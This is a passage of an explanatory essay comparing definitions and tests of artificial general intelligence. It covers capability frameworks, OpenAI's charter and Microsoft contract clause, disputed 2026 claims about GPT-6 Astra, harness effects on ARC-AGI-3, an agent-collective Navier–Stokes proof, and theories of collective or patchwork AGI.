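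It is also debatable whether a single gap should count for so much. Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953, still scored above average on IQ tests. Few people would deny that he was intelligent, but he could not have done the pump company's accounts for a month. Fourati's penalty makes sense as a judgement of how much a system could do on its own over weeks, but less as a judgement of how well it thinks at any given moment.

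### A profile in place of a total

Google DeepMind's newer framework avoids the averaging problem by keeping the scores separate. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Legg and Morris, 2026) divides thinking into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these.

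An assessor would give the system many tests of each faculty, using questions that its developers had never seen. A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would then take the same tests under the same conditions. The resulting profile would show what percentage of those people the system beats in each faculty.

Both frameworks have ten parts, but the parts differ. Hendrycks and colleagues treat mathematics and general knowledge as separate domains. Burnell and colleagues include knowledge under memory and give attention, metacognition and social cognition their own categories. They measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, while Hendrycks and colleagues count it as a tenth of the score. For the human standard, Burnell and colleagues want to measure real people, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues describe what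 a well-educated person should be able to do and leave graders to decide whether the system can do it.

Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the human median in all ten faculties as matching at least half the sample, but most people would not score above the median in all ten, because their abilities are uneven. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do so. The faculties are related, so more people would succeed, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, only about one in eleven would. A system that was average at everything would therefore lack the weak spots that nearly everyone has, and a system that fell below the median in one faculty could still be as general as an ordinary person.

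So far the framework is mainly a plan. The paper's profiles describe imaginary systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In March, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced in *Measuring progress toward AGI* that Google DeepMind was launching a public competition to build tests to fill these gaps.

### A typical person or an Einstein

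Two of DeepMind's founders set different thresholds for AGI. Legg has long described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, a definition that Morris and colleagues place at about Level 2, "Competent", on their scale. He calls a system that meets this standard "minimal AGI". It could not fail at things most people find easy, though it would not need to be brilliant.

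Demis Hassabis asks for more, saying in an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* that an AGI should show "pretty consistent, robust behavior across the board for all cognitive tasks". He also expects it to invent its own hypotheses, which in science comes before there is a problem to solve. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes a test he has proposed, which is whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

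The cut-off date would make it much easier to answer Chollet's question of how much of a system's skill came from training. A modern model was trained on thousands of explanations of general relativity, so reproducing the theory shows only recall. A system trained only on texts that predate the theory would have to work it out.

The test would be hard to run fairly. The world produced far less text before 1911 than it has since, so a failure might reflect a shortage of training material. A success would count only if no later physics had entered the training data through a wrongly dated book or a modern editor's footnote. More importantly, almost every human would fail. The test measures rare originality in one science, so passing it could support a claim to AGI, but the test could not define AGI alone. A system that reliably did everything a competent office worker can do, but never had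 an original idea about physics, would meet Legg's standard for AGI but not Hassabis's.

### Work that people pay for

OpenAI's 2018 charter uses a different kind of standard, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The relevant tasks are those people will pay for, and how much they are willing to pay shows how much each task matters. This appears to answer Majumdar's question about the distribution of tasks.

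It does so only in part, because "most" can refer to hours, wages or the number of occupations. Suppose office staff work 40% of the hours at the pump company and earn 55% of the wages. A system that outperforms all of them but nobody on the factory floor does most of the valuable work measured by wages, but less than half measured by hours. The charter also does not specify whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues suspect that it does not, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021.

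Prices also change when machines take over a task. Companies once employed people to do arithmetic by hand, and that work lost its market value once calculators became cheap. If AI does the same to bookkeeping and translation, the most valuable work left will be whatever AI still does badly. A system could then become more capable every year without ever outperforming people at most of the remaining well-paid work, unless the definition fixes the list of jobs at a particular date.

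Morris and colleagues have two further objections. Some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional understanding, have no clear price, though they may bring in money indirectly. And a system can earn money only after someone puts it to work, so a fully capable one might earn nothing if law, ethics or custom kept it out of use. They would therefore judge a system by what it can do, whether or not anyone uses it.

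### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

The charter's definition of AGI had legal consequences because Microsoft was paying for OpenAI's research. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) follows the arrangement from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, so billions of dollars for the two companies depended on the charter's eleven-word definition.

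In December 2024 the news site The Information reported, based on documents, that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a more concrete definition of AGI in 2023. According to a summary of the report that Willison quotes, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

A sum of money is easier to measure than "most economically valuable work", but profit is a poor sign of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. Conversely, if five companies built equally general systems and competed on price, perhaps none would ever make $100 billion. The threshold made sense as a way to ensure that investors were repaid before the terms changed, regardless of what the systems could do by then.

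Under a new agreement in October 2025, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim (OpenAI, 2025, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*). Less depended on the panel's decision than on OpenAI's earlier, because Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including any made after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first, and OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. The announcement did not give the panel's criteria. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI remained the same.

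Two months later, the companies replaced the AGI condition with fixed dates. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison concludes from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that it is gone.

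### What each yardstick leaves out

The definitions differ in four respects that would matter to anyone planning to use such a system.

| Yardstick | Physical work | Learning on the job | Running cost | Acting without supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Not required | Must be able to learn new skills | Ignored | Rated on a separate scale |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Excluded | 10 points out of 100 | Ignored | Not scored |
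| Burnell and colleagues | Includes control of movement, but not yet touch | Learning and memory are separate faculties | Ignored | Not scored |
| OpenAI's charter | Unclear | Only if the work needs it | Not stated | Required |
| Reported profit threshold | Only if it earns money | Only if it earns money | Counts, because costs reduce profit | Not required |

The ability-based definitions mostly leave out physical skills, which at the pump company would exclude the work of everyone who assembles, installs or repairs a pump. That is reasonable if the purpose is to study thinking, but it means a system could score 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale while the factory still needed all its mechanics. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

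Cost is the main difference between matching a worker and replacing one. If an AI prepares the annual report as well as the accountants do but costs ten times as much to run, it has human-level ability, but the accountants keep their jobs. A company may also replace people with a system that does somewhat worse work at a hundredth of the price. Ability scores therefore do not predict employment, and layoffs are not evidence of AGI.

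Learning is harder to compare because the definitions set different requirements. Morris and colleagues require the ability to learn new skills, but a system might learn one during a conversation and lose it when the conversation ends. Burnell and colleagues add that a robust system should retain what it learns over time. A system that had to relearn a company's filing system every day would pass a test of learning but be of limited use to the company.

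Morris and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice people make about a system. Their separate autonomy scale runs from no AI, through tools and collaborators, to fully independent agents, and the owners of a very capable AGI might decide to use it only as a tool. OpenAI's charter makes autonomy part of the definition, so a system that answered every question very well but acted only when asked would not qualify. The imagined central system at the pump company would have to start work without being asked, which a machine might never do even if it passed every test of ability described here.

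## Has any existing system met a definition of AGI?

Some researchers have said for years that AGI already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University announced in a 2023 essay that it had arrived, on the grounds that language models could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system gains a much broader range of abilities by mastering it. Also in 2023, a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early version of a leading model. Aguilera Briones points out that critics largely agreed with the team about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

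The same dispute returned in September 2026 over a far more capable model, and this time heads of companies were making the claim.

### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said the model that crossed most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next.

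Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Texas, and added that another 400,000 chips would come into use. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February.

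AGI Society observes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The Next Web, however, credits Brockman with a definition, systems "generally smarter than humans", which it attributes to OpenAI's charter. The charter actually refers to economically valuable work, and neither phrase comes with a way to check whether a system meets it.

Huang had previously used more specific definitions of AGI. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (Wu, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the affair, recalls that in 2024 Huang predicted AGI within five years if it meant passing almost any human examination. In March 2026 he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that AGI was already here, judged by whether an AI could create a company worth $1 billion. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that Huang's September post did not mention that standard. Gil Luria, a technology analyst,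 told Roytburg that such a company remains "a hypothetical" until one person with a model, or an agent alone, builds one.

Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

### What Astra had done, and what nobody had tested

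A week after the launch, AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed since 1950. The most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar environments. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, which is close to the efficient learning that Chollet calls intelligence. ARC Prize nevertheless said it was not claiming AGI, and one of its founders, Mike Knoop, wrote that the evidence was not there yet.

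OpenAI reported uneven results for Astra. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics test and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office processes. Wu concludes that Astra matches or beats people when the rules are clear and someone can check the answer, but still fails often when the work is long and its goal is vague.

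That is a plausible reading, but the percentages alone do not show how Astra compares with people. Its 41.4% on AutomationBench would be impressive if skilled office workers scored 35%, but poor if they scored 95%. Without a human score for comparison, nobody can place Astra on the levels that Morris and colleagues proposed, which depend on percentiles of skilled adults.

The older proposals are harder still to apply. In Alan Turing's imitation game, a judge tries to tell a human and a machine apart by conversing with them. The Lovelace Test asks whether a machine can produce something that its designers cannot explain by how they built it. For both, AGI Society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. A newer model is unlikely to be worse at conversation, but this is an inference rather than a test of Astra. Other proposals on the list require more than a model. The coffee test, named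 after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee, so Astra would need a robot to take it. AGI Society acknowledges that several proposed dimensions of general intelligence have not been directly evaluated on Astra.

Some critics would not accept high scores on every test as proof of AGI. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus responded to an essay in *Nature* that claimed AGI had arrived. They argue that such claims confuse benchmark results, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. This objection is strongest against tests whose questions resemble a model's training data. It is weaker against ARC-AGI-3, which its designers built to be unfamiliar, though its small games cover little of what people do.

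### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Marcus had already put his own standard in writing. On 30 December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected much faster progress. Marcus and Brundage listed ten tasks, in roughly rising order of difficulty:

1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without inventing anything.
2. Do the same for a new novel, including what it implies but does not state.
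3. Write short biographies and obituaries as good as those in the New York Times, without invented facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without making up cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
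8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, also with little or no help.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, again almost unaided.
10. Turn proofs from published mathematics into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do eight of these tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage will give $20,000. A panel of judges will decide. Ten separate systems would not count, but engineers may adapt one system to each task at a modest cost. The suggested amount is about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

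When Astra appeared, Marcus raised the list again and wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks (quoted in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*). He was describing what had been demonstrated, so this doesn't show that Astra tried the tasks and failed. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the fourth task, although those environments are much smaller than commercial video games. A proof of the Navier–Stokes problem has a good claim to meet the ninth, but a stronger OpenAI model than Astra found it.

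Forrester, a consultancy, objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence, not AGI. Marcus and Brundage's classification supports this, as they class four tasks as ones ordinary adults might manage, two as work for experts, and four as the limits of the most proficient humans. A system that did all the ordinary and expert tasks perfectly would score only six, and would still have to win prizes, or do something equally rare, to reach eight. Even the "ordinary" group includes writing obituaries for the New York Times, which few adults could do.

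Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but not that a lower score would show a lack of it, so the list cannot refute Huang's claim. Marcus's complaint that Huang gave no definition does not depend on the list.

Forrester's own standard is much lower. The firm judged that Astra had just reached "competent AGI", the first of four stages it had described in 2025, because the model wrote its own software tools during ARC-AGI-3 and improved as it played. Forrester defines AGI as software that acts autonomously across domains. But its first stage only requires a system to work effectively in a specific domain under close supervision, so a system could reach that stage without being autonomous or general.

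### Testing the economic definition

The most direct evidence on the definition in OpenAI's charter came after the September dispute. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do and measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as the human professional's. At the time, the best agent succeeded in 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% and GPT-6 Astra about 21%.

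The model that prompted Brockman and Huang to speak of AGI therefore fell short of the professionals on about four projects in five. Fable 5.2 did far better, but 41.3% is not "most". The charter also requires a system to outperform humans, whereas the index counts a tie as a success. The index covers only work that a freelancer can do remotely, which leaves out the work of nurses, electricians and most managers.

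A success rate also counts every project equally, whatever its value. If a model succeeds at 41 of 100 projects, and those 41 paid $200 each while the other 59 paid $2,000 each, it can do about 6% of the work measured by price. If the two prices were swapped, it could do about 87%. A system could therefore pass 50% on the index while still failing at the projects that hold most of the economic value, or meet the charter's standard for this kind of work well before it passed 50%.

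Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, prefers to look at interest rates. He told Roytburg that each extra percentage point of expected economic growth should add about a point to real (after-inflation) interest rates. If investors believed the forecasts of 10% growth that some heads of AI companies have made, real rates would be near 10%, and in September they were far below that. This is good evidence of what investors expect but weaker evidence of what the machines can do, because investors may be mistaken and a capable system raises growth only when companies use it. Halperin also had an older model, GPT-5.6, move his music playlists from one service to another. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

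The table applies eight standards to Astra alone, so that only the definition changes from row to row.

| Standard | Astra's record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: doing tasks beyond those it was directly trained for | Operates software and plays unfamiliar games | Met, as it was by models in 2023 |
| Forrester: "competent AGI" | Builds tools and learns within a session | Barely met, in Forrester's judgement |
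| Chollet: learning new tasks efficiently | Fewer actions than the median human on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | Strong evidence, from one kind of task |
| Morris and colleagues: Level 2 at most cognitive tasks | High scores, but few comparisons with skilled adults | Unknown |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | No demonstrated success, according to Marcus | Not shown; the bet runs until the end of 2027 |
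| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100 points across ten domains | Loses what it has learned when a run ends | Not met, because of long-term memory |
| Huang's standard in March: creating a $1 billion company | No known example by September | Not met |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | About 21% on the Remote Labor Index | Not met |

The third row would be less favourable if it counted all of Astra's training data. Joscha Bach, another early adopter of the term AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. Goertzel, who has used Astra, said that it only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark.

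### Is the term still useful?

Earlier in 2026, before OpenAI announced the AGI era, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "not a super useful term" (Gizmodo, 2026). Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, went further in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, saying it doesn't matter whether these systems are generally intelligent. He is right for most buyers. The pump company needs to know whether Astra can prepare its accounts, how often it makes mistakes and what it costs, and the verdicts in the table don't cover any of this.

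Aguilera Briones explains why the argument persists using the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of "essentially contested" concepts. Two people can agree on every fact about how a country is governed and still disagree about whether it is a democracy, because calling it one is praise as well as description. "Intelligence" works in a similar way. If AGI is such a concept, more evidence about what machines can do will not end the dispute by itself. The disagreement between Marcus and Huang fits this account, since Marcus objected to the missing definition and evidence and did not need to dispute any of Astra's scores.

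When evidence can't settle a question, people can still settle it by agreement. Marcus and Brundage expected very different rates of progress but agreed in writing beforehand on what would count as strong evidence. Their agreement doesn't bind anyone else, including Huang. For public decisions, Aguilera Briones therefore proposes asking who wrote a definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, and who may change it. Huang's claim does badly on all four questions, because a supplier made it without giving a definition and nobody independent certified it.

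Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argues that AGI seems clearly defined when it is far off but becomes vaguer as it gets closer. Brockman described a similar experience to Stratechery, saying that OpenAI had first expected everyone to recognise the moment AGI arrived, but that "it hasn't played out like that at all".

AGI probably never had a clear definition, though. About twenty years ago, a survey collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. The differences between them hardly mattered when machines like Deep Blue failed nearly all of them, but they matter now because Astra meets only some. A term can still be useful without an exact boundary. No one can say exactly when a child becomes an adult, so the law sets an age, and people still use the word "adult" in other contexts.

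Hanna and Bender (2025) are more hostile in *The Myth of AGI*. They argue that definitions of AGI mostly serve the financial interests of whoever is trying to build it, and that the promise of endless abundance helps technology companies attract money and avoid accountability. The events of September 2026 fit their argument, since the boldest claim came from the man selling the chips, in reply to the man whose company built the data centre.

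A financial motive is a reason to demand evidence, but it does not make a claim false. The term AGI began among people with little to sell. Goertzel recalls that in the 1990s, if you talked about building real thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase". Critics of the companies use the term too. One of them, Marcus, helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues that Astra does not meet. Hanna and Bender's description of chatbots as programs proficient only at predicting words is now outdated, because the same model can operate a computer, write software and learn unfamiliar games. Their advice to ask who benefits from a claim of AGI is still sound. It applies equally to a company that plays down the term while a competitor is ahead, which is how Gizmodo interprets Altman's remark.

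## Is the general intelligence the model, the system built around it, or the whole group of agents?

Anyone who says that Astra is or isn't generally intelligent has to decide what the name "Astra" refers to. Two results from September 2026 make this hard. Astra's score on a test rose by more than half when the software around it changed. Thousands of agents also produced a proof that mathematicians had sought for decades, and four accounts of the proof each credited something different.

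### One model with two scores

In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays an unfamiliar game one move at a time. After each move, the harness assembles the context for the next, so it determines how much of its earlier work the model can still use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two ways to do this. The standard harness passes on only the notes the model saves. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it grows too long. In the notation used earlier, *w* is the same in both and only *c* differs.

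Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, but they came from different settings for how much the model reasons before it moves. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. The adapter runs cost less at every setting.

OpenAI (2026) had traced the cause in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

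Astra's 99.9% score needed both the model and the harness that preserved its reasoning. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model, while The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits the harness. How much a harness helps by preserving reasoning depends on how good the model's reasoning is. Sol also had its reasoning preserved, but reached only 38.3%. Sol played the public games while Astra played a semi-private set, but that probably explains little of the gap of about 60 points.

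Whether the adapter should count as part of Astra depends on the comparison. Members of the public set the human baseline for these games, and they could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. A model that loses its reasoning after each move has a handicap they didn't have, so the adapter makes the comparison fairer. Astra outperformed the median human on 96% of levels in the adapter runs. ARC Prize also tried a third harness that let Astra write and run code, and Astra built a maze solver and a program that predicted the movements of patrols. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

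ARC Prize still reports the score from the standard harness, because that harness gives every company's model the same interface. It believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The machine must then play well using only its own written notes, which the human players never had to do.

### Who proved the Navier–Stokes result?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about ninety years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, even when the force acting on the fluid is smooth.

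OpenAI attributes the proof to an internal "system". Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) attributes it to an internal model. OpenAI's post on X, which Smithsonian magazine quotes, credits a group of agents. The opening of Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits mathematicians at OpenAI.

The way the work was organised gives some support to each description. The model, a stronger one than Astra, was still in training. OpenAI's staff had some groups of agents look for a proof that flows always stay smooth and others for a proof that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity (internal friction), in roughly 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems, gave them that solution, and switched them to a further-trained version of the model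 when it became available. They also used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Astra therefore showed that it could formalise a very difficult argument, but not that it could find one. AGI Society cautions that abilities spread across several AI systems are not necessarily Astra's own.

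Choosing between the internal model and the group is harder, because OpenAI has not reported what one instance would have achieved alone. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) while solving the problem. A single instance writing 100 tokens a second would need about 41 years to write as much, so the group worked much faster than one instance could. But many of those tokens may have gone into duplicated work and dead ends, and one instance might have found the proof by itself in a year. To find out, someone would have to give one agent, a hundred agents and ten thousand agents the same total number of tokens and compare the results.

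People outside OpenAI also contributed. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had developed a way of layering infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down. Their construction needed an irregular force, which the prize problem does not allow, so the remaining step was to make it work with a smooth one. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the two were the heroes of the story.

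Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's, to solve a closely related problem. A rumour about their work prompted OpenAI's attempt. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster's complaint that he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the pair's working sessions. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. If that happened, Chollet's objection to crediting a machine with its designers' knowledge would also apply to its users' knowledge.

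### Three ways to build a general intelligence from parts

Long before these results, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo had separated three designs that people tend to run together. Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, distinguishes:

- a single AGI with several modules, which its developers train together as one system
- Comprehensive AI Services, a system of linked AIs that work together to complete tasks
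- a collective AGI, in which many AIs, each generally intelligent, cooperate much as people do.

The modules of a single AGI need not resemble separate agents. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a single model for translation in which one component sent fragments of sentences to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. During training, the experts came to specialise in different features of language, although nobody had assigned them any.

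The engineer Eric Drexler proposed Comprehensive AI Services. He argues that people value AI for the services it performs, such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft, and that each is a bounded task. General ability would come from the full range of services, including the service of developing new ones. Suppose the pump company wants to inspect its castings for cracks and no suitable service exists. A development service would interpret the request, build an inspection system, test it and hand it over. The inspection system could not build anything itself. Drexler sees no practical need to combine the development service and its products in one self-improving agent, which is how AGI is usually pictured.

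Drexler expected broad ability to come from combining narrower systems. He wrote that for AI, generality was "a challenge, not a default", and that it would be surprising if one network architecture were best at Go, face recognition and translation. Developers have since built single models that translate, write software and play unfamiliar games. These models do not strictly contradict him, since they need not be the best at any of these tasks, but they weaken the case for expecting general ability to come from a collection of narrow products. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Ngo called Drexler's ideas important but was sceptical of many of his conclusions.

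Ngo expects a collective because, even if developers train only one AGI, they will want many copies of it to do more work, and the copies will work better if they can share what they find. He compares this with the human species, which took over the world from the chimpanzees because millions of people built on one another's knowledge. No single human was clever enough to do it alone. The members of a collective AGI may start out identical, but they can take on different roles because each is general.

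A central system that creates helpers could take any of these forms. If it starts copies of itself and gives each one instructions, the result is close to a collective AGI, although one member assigns the work, whereas Ngo's members cooperate because it suits each of them. If it builds narrow tools such as the casting inspector, the result is closer to Drexler's services, which include a service for coordinating the others and presenting them through one interface. A user might not be able to distinguish this arrangement from a single general intelligence. If developers trained the central system and its helpers together on one objective, they would have a single AGI with modules, even if the modules ran in different buildings.

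### General ability without a general member

A general intelligence could also emerge without anyone setting out to build one. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They note that an AI agent may reason like a specialist on one problem and fail at an easier one. An agent that cannot do a job can pass it to one that can, or divide it among several. Shared protocols let agents from different companies find and call one another. If enough agents with different strengths joined such a network, together they might do everything a person can do, although no single agent could. Tomašev and colleagues add that buyers will prefer cheap specialists for most jobs, which would keep the network diverse.

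Their example is a financial report. Agent A asks agent B to search for news and company filings, agent C to extract the figures from them, and agent D to run calculations on the figures. Agent A then writes the summary. The group can produce the report even if no member could do so alone. The example illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence that patchwork AGI will appear before a general individual model, because a single capable agent with a search tool and a code interpreter can now do all four jobs.

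Agent A is an orchestrator, and Tomašev and colleagues think that a better orchestrator could make a network general quite suddenly. The agents and their skills would not change, but jobs would start reaching the right agents. An orchestrator is not essential, because agents could also find one another's skills in a directory or buy them. For example, if the pump company's accounting agent needs a valuation of a factory lease, it could buy one from a property firm's agent, which in turn buys local rent data from a third company's agent. Prices and directories connect the three, and none of them needs information about the whole chain. Tomašev and colleagues describe AGI in this form as a "state of affairs" rather than an entity. How soon it could arrive would depend partly on how cheaply companies can connect their agents.

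The network might also include people, which could make the idea trivial, because a group of agents that can ask humans for help can do anything humans can. Tomašev and colleagues argue that whether such a group counts as AGI depends on who sets the objectives. If the agents choose and coordinate the goals and hire people only for narrow expert jobs or physical work, the group still counts as a patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense". At the pump company, an AI network would qualify in this sense if it decided to open a second factory and paid an engineer to inspect the site. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project, by contrast, people chose the problem, moved agents between groups and decided when to share ideas, while the agents did the mathematics.

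Nobody would launch a patchwork AGI on a particular day, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for evidence that it has formed. Their main criterion is that a network routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, over a wide enough range of intellectual work. They would track three things:

- the hardest tasks that the most capable groups of agents can complete
- how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities
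- whether some agents settle into a stable, closely connected cluster, which they call an "intelligence core".

The main criterion would miss one kind of breadth. A group might consist of ten specialists, each excellent in one field, and a program that sends every question to the right one. The group covers all ten fields, but it fails the criterion because every task it completes is one that some member could have done alone. It would still count as general if general intelligence means success at many tasks, but not under Majumdar's definition, because it fails his condition of transfer between tasks.

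A claim about what an agent can do alone also needs a time limit. If one instance could have found the Navier–Stokes proof in a year, then the group could do something its members couldn't do alone within 88 hours, but with a one-year limit the group was only faster.

### When do many agents count as one system?

A group of agents can be a general intelligence only if it makes sense to treat the group as one thing. Four plausible criteria are whether its parts share weights, a memory, a goal or a single point of decision. A group often meets some of these criteria but not others.

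| Case | Same weights | Same memory | Same goal | One point of decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The finance director and the lawyer each use the same model separately | Yes | No | No | No |
| Two companies use the same model to negotiate against each other | Yes | No | No, opposed | No |
| An orchestrator directs subagents that run on three different models | No | Only what they report | Yes | Yes |
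| One agent continues from its saved notes after a model upgrade | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agents that solved Navier–Stokes | Yes, until staff upgraded the model | Only what they shared | Yes | Partly OpenAI's staff |
| Agents from many companies trade services | No | No | No | No |

Shared weights are the easiest criterion to check when deciding whether agents form one system, but the least useful. Two agents running on the same model would count as one system even if they were trying to cheat each other, and an agent would count as a different system whenever its developer upgraded the model. Knowing that agents share weights does help predict their mistakes, because copies tend to make the same ones.

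Shared memory better fits the everyday idea of a single mind, but agents can share memory to different degrees. Subagents usually pass on a summary of their work, and office colleagues do the same without becoming one person.

Agents could also be counted as one system if they share a goal and a single point of decision. This test is closer to how the law treats companies. A firm can sign contracts and pay damages even though its employees have separate minds. Tomašev and colleagues use this comparison to argue that a group of agents could be liable as a group. An orchestrator and its subagents pass the test whatever models they run on, but a market of agents does not. This fits poorly with the patchwork hypothesis, which attributes general intelligence to the market as a whole even though the market has no goal of its own.

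Drexler objects on practical grounds to treating a set of agents as one, because this assumes that a customer can't put a question to one agent and then ask its competitor for a second opinion. The pump company's finance director can get a second opinion from another supplier's agent, but not from a subagent that reports only to its orchestrator. From the outside, the orchestrator and its subagents behave as one system.

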